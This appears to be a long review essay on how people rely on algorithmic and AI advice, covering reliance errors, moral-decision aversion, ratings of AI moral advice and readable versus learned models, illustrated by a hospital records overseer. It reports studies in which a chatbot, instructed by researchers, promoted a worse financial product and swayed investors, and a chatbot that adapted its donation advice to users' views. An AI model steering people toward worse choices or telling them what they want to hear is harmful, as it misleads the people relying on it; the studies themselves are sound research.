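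The same group can both over-rely and under-rely on an algorithm because people make the two errors in different cases. Suppose an AI contradicts someone 100 times and is right in 50 of them, but the person can't tell which. If they switch to its answer 30% of the time, they will follow about 15 wrong recommendations and reject about 35 right ones. Switching more often would lead them to reject fewer right recommendations but follow more wrong ones. To reduce both errors, they have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

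The cadets changed their answers less often than the public (14% against 23% of the time, counting all rounds and both kinds of adviser), so stubbornness could explain why they followed wrong advice less often. But stubbornness alone would also make them reject more of the right advice, and the table shows no sign of that.

The rejection figures are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted the cadet in about 262 of them. The table has 516 cases, so it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and the cadet kept the answer without rejecting any advice.

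If so, the two groups could really differ despite their similar rates of about 45%. In the practice rounds, 77% of the cadets' answers and 52% of the public's were right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, the cadets rejected about half of the right advice that contradicted them, and the public rejected about four-fifths. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. On the same assumption, both groups still rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

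Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who keep their answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. Neither group switched answers significantly more or less often when the advice came from the AI than when it came from the human analyst. This also suggests that much of the under-reliance was egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own judgment over anyone's advice.

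Kahn and colleagues favour military training as the explanation for the cadets' lower rate of over-reliance, but the study can't establish this because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They knew more about AI, came from one country and took part in 2025 rather than 2022. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way. The supposedly well-tested advisers were no more accurate than the others, though trusting such advisers more would be sensible in most settings.

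### Financial advice that people could have checked

In the aircraft task, participants had only seconds to look. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice they could check with a little arithmetic. Participants decided how much of their income to invest in an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the fund's value at the end. Provider B charged 6 units and took 3%. If x is the amount invested in each period, the final value is proportional to

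- (x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A
- (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B.

At x = 50 these come to 43.7 and 42.7, so A is better. At x = 100 they come to 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. At each value of x, the ranking stays the same however the market moves, so nobody could justify the worse choice by their attitude to risk.

The 300 investors who received no advice chose the better provider 64% of the time. Another 600 consulted a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. The share choosing correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points to 87% when the chatbot promoted the better provider, and fell by 29.3 points to 34% when it promoted the worse one.

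The investors had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Without advice, about 36% would have chosen wrongly, and good advice corrected roughly two-thirds of them (23.6 out of 36). Bad advice misled a little under half of the 64% who would have chosen correctly, which is a large effect given that a calculator would have exposed the error. Both figures are net changes, and some individuals may have moved the other way. Most investors don't seem to have questioned the chatbot much, since the most common number of messages they sent it was one.

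The chatbot's wrong advice also swayed people who were good at the task. Among those who invested enough for provider B to be better, 88% chose B without advice, but only 48% did after the chatbot promoted A.

A further 600 investors knew that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, representing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. They followed the chatbot just as much, with 90% choosing correctly after good advice and 35% after bad. The warning may have failed because it didn't reveal which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so investors couldn't tell whether a particular recommendation was biased. A more specific warning might not have worked either. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which telling people that a product was sponsored did not significantly weaken a chatbot's influence.

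Human advisers also misled people. When the advisers were other participants who earned a commission for promoting the worse provider, 49% of investors chose correctly. In a smaller, exploratory group advised by professional financial advisers, 38% did, which was not reliably different from the chatbot result.

### Disclosing how good the adviser is

Telling people how often an adviser is right can work better than telling them about its interests. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. They guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each one and could keep their own guess or switch. A correct final guess on one randomly chosen transcript earned them $3.

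The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Only half of the participants learned its accuracy rate (20%, 40% or 60%) before deciding.

Participants who used the adviser that was right 20% of the time, without knowing its accuracy, were significantly less accurate than they had been on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. The 60% adviser improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew its rate. The 40% adviser did not improve people's accuracy even when they knew its rate.

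Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the over-reliance to expectations. People expected the AI to be better at spotting liars than the weaker advisers actually were, so they followed those advisers too often. The 60% adviser was about as good as they expected, and learning its accuracy changed little. This explanation fits the high initial trust in Jones and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests that people who followed the 60% adviser without knowing its accuracy had not recognised its quality, which probably matched their expectations by luck.

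Each of the three advisers had a different set of transcripts, and people given the 20% adviser's set did worse than chance before seeing any advice. Some of the differences between advisers may therefore come from how hard the transcripts were. The evidence for the effect of disclosing an adviser's accuracy is stronger, because people who knew the accuracy read the same transcripts as people who didn't.

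People can use an accuracy rate to decide how much to rely on an adviser in general, but not to identify which of its guesses are wrong. If the adviser is less accurate than they are, they can ignore it. If it is fairly accurate, they have to either judge each case or follow its advice and accept occasional errors.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Calculating an accuracy rate requires knowing the right answers. Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come. An overseer of disputed cases is likely to face all three problems.

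If the hospital overseer withholds the record and the patient gets worse, the record might have prevented this, or it might have contained nothing useful. If the overseer releases it and the patient recovers, the paramedic might have managed just as well without it. Better information about outcomes would help only with these factual questions, because no measurement can settle whether the patient's need justified breaking confidentiality.

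The overseer may therefore resemble the participants who got no feedback. An overseer could doubt particular recommendations and still rely on the model as much as before. Years of experience might not help, because someone who handles a thousand cases without learning the right answers doesn't find out how often the model was wrong. That experience could still make them more confident.

Partial feedback could also have the opposite effect on the overseer. Patients whose records should have stayed private may complain, but if the overseer wrongly refuses a paramedic, the paramedic may move on to the next emergency and never find out what the record contained. Like the staff in the earlier example, who heard only about the system's errors, the overseer could then lose confidence in a good model without learning how often their own refusals were wrong.

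The hospital could still check some of the facts behind the model's advice, such as whether the caller was a paramedic and whether the patient was in danger. The overseer would then learn how well the model recognises emergencies. But a model that is reliable about such facts may still be wrong about when to break confidentiality, and an overseer who trusts it on the facts could easily come to trust it on confidentiality too.

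## Are people more averse to algorithms in moral decisions?

Psychologists have studied whether people want machines to make moral decisions, how highly they rate machines' moral advice, and whether the advice changes what they do. The results are quite different for each question. Someone who accepts an algorithm's flood forecast may still object to letting it choose whom to rescue. They might also think its moral advice is good but still want a human to decide, or ignore the advice when they act.

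### Who should make the decision?

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked how acceptable people find it for a machine to make decisions in which someone could lose their life or freedom. In most of their experiments, each participant read about either a machine or a human decision-maker, then rated whether it was appropriate for that decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more acceptable. Each of these experiments recruited about 240 people online.

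| Decision | Outcome | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |

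In the surgery scenario, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed for life without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides, and chooses to operate.

People preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well. Another missile experiment, with 459 participants, included both a successful and a failed strike. Success made both the human and the machine more acceptable, but the gap between them did not change reliably. But one good outcome is weak evidence of how well a machine decides in general, so participants could still have expected it to do worse than a human over many cases.

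Bigman and Gray tested this by telling participants how often each decision-maker's choices had good outcomes. When the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. Most people were willing to let a machine make this decision if it was clearly better, but 28% still chose the doctor, whose failure rate was five times as high.

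When people rated only one decision-maker, HealthComp was not reliably more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with a 75% rate, even though they knew that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A hospital may therefore persuade fewer people by publishing its system's success rate alone than by putting it next to the doctors' rate.

People were much more willing to let the machine advise than decide. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. So 96 wanted a human to have the final say, as the hospital overseer does.

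### Do people object because machines have no feelings?

Bigman and Gray attribute much of the aversion to a belief that machines lack a complete mind. In the parole experiment, participants rated the computer somewhat below a human committee on abilities such as thinking and planning (2.73 against 3.88 out of 5) and far below it on the ability to feel emotions such as fear and compassion (1.20 against 3.70). These ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. But people who dislike having a computer decide may rate its mind lower for that reason, and participants in the surgery and missile experiments rated acceptability before they rated mind.

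A more direct test gave weaker support. Participants heard HealthComp say either that it had no emotions, in a flat voice, or that it had them, in an expressive voice. The expressive version raised ratings of its ability to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but didn't make it reliably more acceptable (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings may unsettle people, which could cancel out any benefit. The increase in perceived feeling may also have been too small to matter, since participants in an earlier surgery experiment rated the doctor's ability to feel at 3.96.

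### Does the moral content matter?

All of these experiments used only moral decisions, so they can't show whether people are more averse to machines in moral decisions than in others. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point this out in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* and try to make that comparison.

In two similar experiments, 201 and 405 participants considered six decisions about which of two groups should receive something. One decision was which group should get shop coupons, and another was which group a helicopter should rescue during a flood. Participants read that a person and an algorithm would be equally accurate, then rated which they preferred to make each decision, from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). They also rated how strongly their feelings about each decision reflected their core moral values.

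In the first experiment, people leaned slightly towards the algorithm for the decision with the least moral content (4.4) and towards the person for the one with the most (3.1). The second experiment gave similar results. People therefore seem more averse to algorithms in moral decisions, although even the strongest average preference for a person was less than a point from neutral.

In the second experiment, moral conviction still predicted a preference for the person after Dietvorst and Bartels took the decision's importance into account, and importance itself added little. The preference for a human therefore doesn't seem to arise only because a flood rescue is much more important than a coupon. A decision can be important without raising much of a moral question, which might be why Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis found no clear effect of high stakes.

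The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers couldn't assign moral convictions at random. Decisions that involve people's values may also seem to need more individual treatment, which would be a separate reason to prefer a human under the capability and personalization account.

### Objecting to machines or to maximisation

Dietvorst and Bartels think people object to the way they expect algorithms to decide, which is to select a measurable outcome in advance and then choose whatever should produce the best result on that measure. Dietvorst and Bartels call this maximisation. It resembles consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Many people believe that some acts, such as lying or harming an innocent person, can be wrong even when they lead to better results.

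People mistrust humans who make moral decisions by adding up costs and benefits, and an article from the Oxford Martin School suggests that this could explain why they are reluctant to trust machines. If so, people should also object to a human who decides this way, and they might object less to a machine that follows moral rules.

People expect algorithms to maximise. In an experiment with 707 participants, they rated an algorithm as more likely than a human employee to do so in each of seven decisions a health insurer makes, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another 706 people imagined that their own insurer was about to replace an employee with an algorithm for one of these decisions. They were least inclined to switch insurers if the algorithm would choose who received advertisements (1.81 out of 5), and most inclined if it would decide whether to cover a prescribed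 medicine (3.38). Across the seven decisions, people were more inclined to switch where they found maximisation less acceptable. Nobody in that experiment was asked about replacing the employee with another person, so some may have been reacting to any change in how the insurer handled something they cared about.

The clearest test separated the decision-maker from the method. About 1,600 people read that an insurer needed a new way to decide which medicines to cover. It would use either a new employee or an algorithm, and some participants also learned that the company would train its new decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. These are the average intentions to switch insurers, from 1 to 5:

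| New decision-maker | No mention of maximisation | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People objected more to the employee when the employee had been trained to maximise. The same training made less difference for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected it to maximise. The gap between employee and algorithm fell from 0.81 to 0.42. It should have stayed the same if people objected only to machines, and disappeared if they objected only to maximisation, so they seem to have objected to both.

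Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect a human to keep considering moral rules even after training in maximisation. The remaining gap could therefore still reflect a dislike of maximisation, so attributing half of the aversion to each cause would be too simple.

A more serious problem is that participants didn't learn which outcomes the insurer would maximise. A consequentialist philosopher would normally count everyone's welfare, but a customer told that an insurer is weighing "measurable costs and benefits" could reasonably suspect that it means its own costs. Participants may have objected to a stingy insurer rather than to consequentialist reasoning. An experiment that gave the patients' health as the insurer's goal would help to separate these explanations.

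A paper by Laakasuo, discussed in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, suggests that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in the name of a patient's autonomy. If this finding is reliable, it counts against the idea that people object to machines as such. It fits better with an objection to maximisation, because respecting a patient's autonomy usually means accepting their choice even when another would lead to a better outcome.

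In the records case, the model's recommendation could easily look like maximisation, because releasing the record breaks confidentiality to get a better result. Someone who objects to it might have the same objection if a doctor proposed releasing the record for that reason.

### How highly do people rate the advice?

People who don't want a machine to make moral decisions may still be impressed by its explanations of right and wrong. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an action, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. The language model GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a university student wrote the other. The researchers picked the best passages by 68 students, but used GPT-4's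 first answer each time.

Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. On average, they sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student. They also rated GPT-4 as more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the student, but no more compassionate. After learning that a computer had written one passage in each pair, they identified it correctly about 71% of the time.

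The same people were fairly reluctant to ask a chatbot for moral advice, rating their willingness at 2.4 out of 5. They therefore thought less of AI as a moral adviser than their ratings of its unlabelled writing would suggest.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared moral advice from GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

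These ratings measure how good the advice seems to readers, and good writing could account for much of that. In the first study, GPT-4's passages were about a quarter longer than the students'. 70% of participants said the passages differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the result to style. One remedy is to make the styles more alike. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study that gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example before comparing its advice with his.

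The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that the difficulty of the questions is another reason for caution. Most people can tell whether an explanation of why robbery is wrong makes sense. But a reader who doesn't know how to resolve one of the column's dilemmas is less able to tell which of two answers is correct, and may prefer the one that sounds more careful.

Myers and Everett (2025) found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones when both gave identical advice. By contrast, in Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot rated it as more trustworthy than other participants rated a human adviser, but the chatbot's advice was also longer and better argued. People may start with less trust in an AI moral adviser than in a human one and still end up trusting it more because of what it writes.

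### Does the advice change what people do?

The chatbot in Maier and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect on donations, perhaps because it suggested much the same sums as the human advisers. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave all the money to charity in all 20 attempts. They conclude that in conversation it had adapted to the views of the people it was advising.

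An adviser that adapts in this way can get high ratings without changing anyone's mind. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable and reassuring also tended to think the adviser was less manipulative, whether it was a chatbot or a person.

The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect on donations. People who talked to the chatbot gave £4.60 less on average than people who received no advice, and the published test implies a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. Unlike the no-advice group, participants who received advice had also named a sum before the conversation, and committing to a figure may have made them less open to changing it.

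Other research has found that AI advice does influence moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports this effect even when the advice came without reasons. Aharoni and colleagues cite research in which a language model's advice had a similar influence whether people thought it came from the model or from a human moral adviser.

These findings may differ because donating more costs real money, whereas judging a hypothetical case costs nothing. But advice can also affect decisions that involve real money. Maier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a human. They also cite economic games in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did (Babin and Chauhan, 2026).

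The direction of the advice seems a better explanation. Leib and colleagues' advisers pushed people towards dishonesty, while the donation chatbot mostly supported what people already wanted. A records system that always argued for release could therefore influence an overseer more than a chatbot that first asked for the overseer's opinion, even if the overseer preferred the chatbot.

### What is too much weight when there is no agreed right answer?

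As in the records case, checking an algorithm's accuracy can settle only the factual part of a moral decision. If HealthComp recommends surgery and the child recovers, we learn that the operation worked, but not whether it was right to risk his life without his parents' consent.

A simplified version of the surgery case shows where accuracy helps. Suppose the child will certainly be paralysed without the operation, and that the operation will cure him unless it kills him. Someone who thinks his death would be *k* times as bad as his paralysis can compare the expected harms:

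- operating: 0.05 × *k*
- not operating: 1

Operating is better if *k*, the number of times worse death is than paralysis, is below 20. If a more accurate algorithm puts the risk of death at 10%, operating is better only if *k* is below 10. The new estimate should change the mind of someone who thinks death is 15 times as bad as paralysis, but not of someone who thinks it is 5 or 50 times as bad. The algorithm's accuracy is a good reason to accept its estimate of the risk, but not any particular value of *k*. Someone who thinks nobody should take such a risk without the parents' consent would reject the whole calculation.

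HealthComp's 95% success rate has the same limitation, because somebody had to decide what counts as a success. If that definition leaves out consent, raising the rate won't resolve an objection about consent.

The usual definition of "algorithm aversion" depends on comparing the algorithm's accuracy with a human's, so it can't apply where nobody can measure accuracy. Bigman and Gray use "aversion" to mean finding a machine's moral decision less acceptable than a human's, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone might reasonably want a person to make life-and-death decisions because a person can answer for them afterwards. Algorithm appreciation is easier to apply to moral decisions because researchers can test for it without knowing whether the advice is right.

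Agreement with experts can't easily replace accuracy, because the experts disagree. Dietvorst and Bartels report a survey of 73 professors who specialise in ethics, in which 27% endorsed utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. Another 37% endorsed deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, and 22% endorsed virtue ethics, which focuses on character. *Limitations of Computational Morality* makes the more basic point that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible, and that this assumption needs examination.

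Some moral questions do have answers that almost everyone accepts, such as whether a hospital should release a patient's record to a curious neighbour. The hospital could test its model on many such cases, and a model that failed them would deserve little trust. Passing them would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the important considerations in clear cases all support the same answer. The test would therefore reveal little about how the model handles a conflict between confidentiality and a medical emergency.

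People can still give moral advice too much weight by their own standards. They may adopt a view because the adviser flattered them or wrote at length, though they would be embarrassed to give that as their reason. Or they may follow a recommendation that comes without an argument, even though they have no reason to think the adviser's moral judgment is better than their own.

A hospital could measure how much a model's endorsement sways its overseers without first settling which decisions are right. It could give all of them the same practice case about whether to release a record, with the same arguments on each side, and randomly vary which option the model appears to favour. If 70% release the record when the model favours release and 40% do so when it favours withholding, the endorsement has changed the decision of about three overseers in ten. Whether that is too much depends on how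 much the overseers, after seeing this result, think the endorsement should have counted.

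## Do people trust an explicit rule more than a learned model?

The hospital overseer can read the records rule in advance but can't look up why the learned model favours releasing the record, so many people would expect the overseer to trust the rule more. In the MIT Sloan business school article *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown writes that earlier research made the same assumption about "interpretable" AI models, whose workings people can see. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic behind algorithmic decisions.

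Experiments give little support to the expectation that people trust an explicit rule more than a learned model. People have generally followed readable algorithms about as much as unreadable ones, and employees at one large company followed the readable one less.

### Stocking a fashion retailer's shops

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at Tapestry, the company behind the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Two algorithms advised Tapestry's product allocators, who decide how many of each item to send to each shop.

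For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. This is an explicit rule because anyone with the sales figures and the weights can calculate it. For the other half, a machine-learning model made recommendations using 16 weeks of data and information such as promotions and holidays. Both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgments.

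The allocators accepted the learned model's recommendations more often than the readable rule's, and made better decisions with the model. When they overruled the rule, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and earned less.

DeStefano and colleagues report that the two algorithms performed at a similar level, so accuracy was not a good reason to prefer the learned model. But the allocators may not have known this. The learned model took account of holidays, while the other algorithm looked only at the past three weeks, so some allocators may have followed the learned model because it seemed better informed, not because they couldn't interpret it.

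Two algorithms that perform equally well on average can also make different mistakes. An average of the past three weeks will miss a rise in demand just before a holiday, and an allocator who notices this has a good reason to send more stock. But results got worse overall when allocators overruled the rule, so their bad corrections must have outweighed any sensible ones.

### Correcting a rule one can read

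To find out why the allocators behaved this way, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They propose two explanations. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a readable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it.

Suppose the rule gives last week's sales a weight of 50%, the week before 30% and the week before that 20%. If a shop sold 10 handbags, then 10, then 40, the rule predicts

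0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25

An allocator can see that the 40 is pulling the forecast up. They may decide that a coach party visited the shop, and send only 10 bags. This is a good correction if they are right, but if the bag has become popular, the shop will run out.

In the interviews, allocators often described making up stories about how the rule's inputs led to its recommendations, and these stories led them to overrule it. Such stories are much harder to make up about a model that combines 16 weeks of data in ways that are hard to follow. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against a model after seeing its errors, but someone who can read a formula may find fault with a recommendation before anyone knows whether it is wrong.

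The second explanation is that the allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the learned model. People who are unsure what to do often follow others they assume know more, which psychologists call social proof. According to Brown, the researchers think the learned model was accepted both because these colleagues were involved and because it was hard to question.

Interviews can show how employees explain their decisions, but not how much each mechanism contributed. The two algorithms differed in data, complexity and colleagues' involvement as well as readability, so we can't tell how the allocators would have treated a readable rule that their colleagues had helped to write, or an unreadable model from an outside supplier.

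### The same model, shown or hidden

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) separated readability from these other differences by changing how they presented a model while keeping its predictions the same. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the model's help.

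The model was a linear regression, which predicts a price by adding a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. In its simpler version, the predicted price of an apartment rose by $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model had learned these amounts from past sales, but anyone who could see them could use the model as an explicit rule.

In the first experiment, about half of the 998 participants who had a model saw these amounts, while the rest saw only its predictions. Some had the two-feature version and others had an eight-feature version that was about equally accurate. Another 252 participants had no model.

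Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. For each new apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one. People who saw the simple formula reported slightly more confidence in the model (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

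All the groups with a model estimated ordinary prices better than the group without one. Those with a model would have done better still by adopting its predictions, but seeing the formula didn't persuade them to.

The third experiment measured weight on advice. Participants estimated the prices of 12 apartments before hearing about the model, then revised each estimate after seeing its prediction. Weight on advice again did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes other experiments using the same measure in which interpretability had no significant effect on trust.

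However, a readable rule can influence people in a way that weight on advice doesn't measure. In a pilot, participants made each first estimate after seeing the model value earlier apartments. Those with the readable two-feature model made first estimates closer to its predictions, before seeing its prediction for that apartment, probably because they had learned the formula and begun to use it themselves. Suppose the model values an apartment at $1.2 million. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1 million has a weight on advice of 0.5. Someone who has learned the formula and moves from $1.1 million to $1.15 million has the same weight on advice, despite ending up much closer to the model's prediction.

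In the third experiment, another group saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert". They gave the advice about as much weight as people who thought it came from a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that Logg and colleagues found a preference for the algorithm because participants in Logg's studies had less experience with the adviser. The "Human Expert" label could also explain the difference, because Logg and colleagues mostly compared the algorithm with other participants rather than with an expert.

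### Overlooking the model's mistakes

Seeing how a model works might help people notice when it goes wrong. To test this, the researchers used apartments that exposed a flaw in the formula. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. In the first two experiments, their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model valued it lower, and the formula's price is hard to defend. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made worse price estimates but didn't stay significantly closer to the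 model's prediction.

The table compares the four experiments. The second row compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one.

| Task | Experiment 1: New York prices | Experiment 2: lower prices | Experiment 3: own estimate first | Experiment 4: warning for some |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing what the model would predict | Visible two-feature model easiest | Visible two-feature model easiest | Not tested | Not tested |
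| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Correcting its price for three bathrooms | Worse with a visible model | Worse with a visible model | No significant difference | Worse with a visible model, unless warned |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment before the model appeared, so they may have been more likely to notice the layout. Anchoring is another possible explanation. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula were better at working out the model's inflated prediction, and this high figure may have influenced their own estimate.

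The 800 people in the fourth experiment did not guess the model's prediction, so that guess could no longer act as an anchor. Half were also warned when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula still corrected the model less than those who didn't. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. This supports the idea that people had overlooked the unusual layout, since the warning contained no information about the formula.

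But for one of the apartments, a smaller difference may have remained even with the warning (p = .10). That apartment had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, and the formula gave it the same price as a 1,050-square-foot apartment with one bathroom.

The researchers had found this flaw by reading the formula. They noticed the large amount it added for each bathroom and designed apartments to exploit it, which would have been harder with a hidden model. A readable rule can therefore help someone who has time to look for weaknesses in advance, even if it distracts someone deciding a case. The hospital's lawyers might find a gap in the records rule that an overseer would miss while handling a request.

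### Too much correction or too little

The allocators overruled a readable algorithm too often, while the people pricing apartments corrected a readable model too little when it was badly wrong. These results are compatible because the two groups had different knowledge. An allocator knows the products and can easily think of reasons why a sales forecast is wrong. Someone pricing apartments in an unfamiliar city knows less about the market, and may accept a formula's price because the arithmetic is clear.

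Results from the eight-feature model suggest that ordinary people may also second-guess a formula they can read. In the first two experiments, people who could see all eight amounts deviated more from the model on ordinary apartments than people in the other groups with a model, and their estimates were less accurate. The researchers think the extra information may have overwhelmed them. They also mention that the formula subtracted money for each additional room, to allow for the overlap between total rooms and bedrooms. This may have looked like a mistake to people who didn't know the reason. If that made them follow the model less, they were acting much like the allocators. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test which explanation was right.

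Explanations can also make a learned model partly readable. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency, where counsellors rated newly registered people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. They saw the model's assessment, which they could keep or override, and some also saw the six features that contributed most to it. The paper argues from its results that explanations can introduce human biases and make people more confident in some options than others, however accurate the model is.

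A list of features could easily lead to the kind of troubleshooting that DeStefano and colleagues describe. A counsellor who sees that someone's age raised their risk may remember an older client who quickly found work, and lower the risk assessment. The model may already have learned from thousands of such cases, but the counsellor can't see that from the list.

### Does it help if experts choose the inputs?

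People may also trust an explicit rule because a person wrote it. The allocators' colleagues had helped develop the learned model, which may have given it some of the same appeal. Kornowicz and Thommes (*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, 2024) tested a limited form of human involvement, in which experts choose the information a model uses.

The study's 216 participants in the UK diagnosed heart disease from patients' details and predicted football results. For each case, they gave an answer, saw a model's advice and could then change their answer, earning 20 pence if they were right. An algorithm, experts or a combination of the two had selected the model's inputs. About half of the participants chose among these three methods, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest.

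Participants who could choose how the model's inputs were selected preferred a combination of experts and an algorithm, followed by experts alone and then the algorithm alone, although the pattern differed between medicine and football. Among participants who had no choice, the selection method had no significant effect on how much they relied on the model's advice. Letting people choose the method didn't increase their reliance either. Participants relied on the model more for medical decisions than for football, so the subject seems to have mattered more than who selected the inputs.

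With only 107 people spread across three methods, the study could have missed a modest difference. All the models had also learned from data, so the experiment can't show whether people would rely more on a rule that experts had written in full. It does suggest that people may like a model more when an expert's name is added, but not follow it more. At Tapestry, colleagues' involvement seemed to matter more, perhaps because the allocators knew and respected the people who had tested the model.

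### When the rule is binding

In all these studies, the readable algorithm only made predictions. Deciding when to depart from it was part of the allocators' job, so an allocator who overruled it might have lost the company sales but hadn't disobeyed anyone. The hospital's records rule governs conduct, so an overseer who departs from it may be doing something wrong even if the patient benefits. The allocators' willingness to overrule a sales forecast is therefore weak evidence of how willing the overseer would be to break the records rule.

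Overconfident troubleshooting could still affect how people treat a binding rule. The overseer may read the ban on releasing records to third parties, decide that it is meant to keep out journalists and curious relatives, and conclude that it was never meant for paramedics. But the hospital may have written it after someone obtained a record by pretending to be a paramedic. The overseer would then be correcting the rule because of a plausible but mistaken story, like the allocator with the coach party.

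The apartment experiments suggest the opposite risk. An overseer who focuses on whether a request meets the rule's conditions might miss something unusual about it, such as the caller giving the wrong date of birth for the patient. But this is only a possibility, since a single written sentence is much less distracting than a screen of numbers.
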